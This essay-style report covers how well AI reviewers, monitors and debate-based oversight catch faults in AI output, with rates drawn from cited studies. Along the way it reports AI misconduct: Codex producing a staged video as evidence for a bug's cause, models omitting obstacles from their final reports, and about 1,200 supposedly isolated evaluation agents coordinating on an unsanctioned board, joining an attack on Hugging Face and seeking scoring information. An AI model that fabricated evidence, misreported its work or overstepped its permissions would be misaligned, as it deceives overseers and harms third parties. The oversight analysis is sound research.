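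Luu asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex which change had introduced a bug. Codex named a plausible change and produced a convincing video in which the feature worked before the change and failed after it. Luu then tried to reproduce the bug by hand and found that the video came from an artificial environment built to show that result. Evidence attached to a change speeds up review, but it is much stronger if the agent submitting the change didn't produce it.

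### How well AI reviewers do

An AI reviewer reads an output and reports possible faults. Its false-alarm rate, the share of sound outputs it flags, matters as well as its detection rate, because people have to deal with the alarms.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 changes are faulty, and an AI checker flags 80% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. It flags about 58 changes, of which only eight are faulty. If each review takes 48 minutes, people can check the flagged changes in about 46 hours, compared with 800 hours for all 1,000. The AI misses two faulty changes, and people may wrongly dismiss some of the other eight because most of the flags are false alarms.

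The published rates vary widely with the task. Son and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, gave models 83 published papers containing 91 known errors, each serious enough for a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors. Only 6.1% of its reports matched a known error, so a reader would have had to check about 16 reports for each match. Some of the unmatched reports may have been genuine errors that nobody had recorded. Models have improved a great deal since o3, so these rates are out of date, but the test shows how many reports an AI reviewer can produce for each real error.

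Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that the company's engineers marked fewer than 1% of the automated reviewer's findings as incorrect, a much better figure. Anthropic sells the tool, and the figure measures false alarms, not missed faults. The setup around a model seems to matter as much as the model. Luu relays an engineer's complaint about spending a day on security reports from Anthropic's Mythos model, many of them worthless. Luu had no known false alarms with a model he believed was less capable, because he had independent agents repeatedly try to confirm each bug.

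Whether a person and an AI together do better than either alone depends partly on which of them is better at the task. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 106 experiments and found that teams of people and AI did worse on average than the better of the two working alone. Teams did better than either alone when the person was better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better, presumably because people overruled good advice. The experiments are from 2020 to 2023, and AI has since become better than people at many more tasks.

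Code review has produced a more encouraging result. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. It caught more bugs than contractors paid to review the same code, but it also reported some that didn't exist. Contractors working with the model caught about as many bugs as it did alone and reported fewer false ones. The contractors helped by rejecting false alarms, which is easier than finding bugs unaided.

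### When checkers share blind spots

An organisation can run several AI reviewers on the same output. If each misses 20% of faults and their misses are independent, two of them together miss only 20% of 20%, or 4%. If they miss exactly the same faults, the second adds nothing and the pair still misses 20%. In general, two checkers that each miss a share m both miss

m² + φm(1 − m)

where φ is the correlation between their misses. With m at 20% and φ at 0.5, the pair misses 12%, three times as much as the independent calculation promises.

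Adding more checkers doesn't solve this. Suppose that 10% of faults are invisible to every model and that each model also misses a ninth of the rest by chance, which gives the same 20% overall. Two models together would then miss about 11% of faults, and ten would still miss about 10%.

The evidence suggests that models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared over 350 models and found that on one set of questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random among three wrong options would have produced agreement a third of the time. More accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more alike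 as the models improve, and that a model used as a judge favours models similar to itself. These studies used questions with known answers, so they don't give a value of φ for reviewing code or reports.

Repeated checks can still remove errors that vary from one run to the next. Son and colleagues' models rarely found the same error twice in eight runs, so several runs should find more errors than a single run. Luu reports that asking the same question several times helps, and that giving the agents different roles, including a contrarian one, helps more for the same money. But agreement among the agents doesn't make a claim true. *Managing Verification Debt* warns that claims that support one another in a circle provide no independent corroboration.

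A less accurate checker can be more useful than a better one that shares the AI's blind spots, provided its own are different. If a person misses 40% of faults independently of the AI, the two together miss 8%, compared with 11% for the two similar models above. This only works if the person judges independently. Reviewers who see the AI's verdict first tend to repeat its mistakes, so they should record their own view before looking at it.

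You and colleagues see a related danger in training AI to predict the scores that human referees would give. Such a tool reproduces the referees' shortcuts and produces more verdicts without any more checking. They want AI to produce evidence that people can inspect, such as a rerun experiment, and they measure the effort this takes as

c/κ

where c is the cost of a check and κ, between 0 and 1, is how decisive the result is. If a quick AI opinion costs one minute and κ is 0.02, its effective cost is 50 minutes, more than a 30-minute rerun that nearly settles the question.

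### Weaker judges and stronger systems

If AI systems become better than their reviewers at a task, the reviewers may be unable to judge the work directly. Scalable oversight refers to methods that weaker judges can use to supervise stronger systems. One example is OpenAI's code critic, which lets contractors catch bugs they would have missed.

In debate, two copies of a strong model argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. The debaters could read a story, while the judges saw only the question, the arguments and quotations that software had confirmed were in the text. Human judges chose the right one of two answers 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate. When weaker models judged, accuracy rose from 48% to 76%.

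The judges had the advantage of knowing that the quotations were real. Debate reduces a long search to a few passages that a judge can weigh. This works when a short piece of evidence can settle the question. It should help less when the fault is an omission or when recognizing it requires expertise that the judge lacks.

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) measured how well weaker models oversee stronger ones as the gap in ability widens. They had models play oversight games against opponents rated 400 points higher on the Elo scale, which in chess means the stronger player should win about ten games out of eleven. The weaker overseer succeeded in 51.7% of debates but in only 10.0% of games that required finding a flaw hidden in code. Success fell further against even stronger opponents. These games between 2025 models may not match real supervision,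 but the results suggest that the best method depends heavily on the task and that no method tested lets a weak overseer reliably supervise a much stronger system.

### What a summary leaves out

Summaries save more reading than any other kind of help. Someone who reads 238 words a minute saves about 20 minutes by reading a 200-word summary instead of a 5,000-word report. But readers can check only what the summary includes, and if it leaves out something important, they can't tell from the summary alone.

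In November, OpenAI reported this problem in its own models (*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, 2026). The new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests and took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

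Suppose an agent meets a serious obstacle in 100 of 1,000 tasks and omits it from 30 final reports. The user then receives 930 reports that mention no obstacle, and 3% of them omit one. If the agent omits obstacles from 60 reports instead, the share rises to 6%. Each report looks the same to the user in both cases, so even a careful reader couldn't tell that the agent had become less reliable.

Summaries can also drop the limits of a claim. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, examined 4,900 summaries from ten models. The odds that a summary made a broader claim than the research supported were nearly five times as high for the models as for human writers. If a trial tested a treatment only on young men and the summary mentions only that it "works", the reader can't learn about that limit from the summary.

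Software can supply some facts without relying on the model, such as which files changed and which commands failed. Reviewers can compare a random sample of summaries with the full records to see how often the summaries omit something important.

### Watching the agents themselves

An agent can do harm while it works, even if its final output is fine. But if 1,200 agents each leave a record of 10,000 words, one person would need about 840 hours to read everything once. Developers therefore run AI monitors that review what agents do and pass suspicious cases to people.

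Anthropic's *Claude Code Auto Mode* gives error rates for a monitor that decides whether the company's coding agent may act without asking the user. The monitor wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. It missed 17% of the real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, but there were only 52 such cases, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. Such a monitor may well be an improvement for users who would otherwise approve nearly everything, but even its low false-alarm rate can create a lot of work. If agents took a million actions a day and each false alarm took a person two minutes to review, the 4,000 false alarms would occupy 17 people full time.

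Judging agents one at a time can miss what they do together. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, August 2026) examined an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation from July. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents seemed to be looking more for information about how the evaluation was scored than for the answers. A reviewer who assumed each agent worked alone would have had no reason to compare their messages.

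Reid and colleagues list two further limits. Oversight of many agents can become overloaded before people have time to intervene, and some oversight methods depend on properties of current models that may not last. For example, people can follow messages between agents only while the agents write in a form people can read.

METR's October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) also examined how far Anthropic's safeguards can be trusted. Anthropic had concluded that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. METR's best guess was that this was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect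 a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led METR to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

### Who checks the checker?

A machine that checks AI output can make mistakes, so its work needs checking too. If a second machine does that, somebody has to check the second machine. AI review can therefore seem to move the human bottleneck only one step later.

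This objection largely doesn't apply to formal verification. The kernel is small enough for experts to examine, it stays the same from one proof to the next, and other people can write a second one and compare the results. AI reviewers are too large and changeable to check this way, but an organisation can measure how often they fail without redoing all their work.

Suppose an AI reviewer passes 10,000 changes a month. Reading them all at 48 minutes each would take 8,000 hours. Reading a random sample of 299, which can rule out a 1% fault rate, would take about 240 hours. The team can also plant 100 known faults. If the AI misses 20 of them, its miss rate for faults of that kind is probably between 12% and 28%.

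Auditing a checker takes far less time than reading everything, but it gives less protection. A rate below 1% still allows up to 100 faulty changes a month. Planted faults resemble those people already know about, and may not reveal blind spots that several models share. The results also go out of date whenever the supplier replaces the model. Repeating the 240-hour audit every month takes one and a half full-time reviewers, who must still be able to find the faults that the machine misses.
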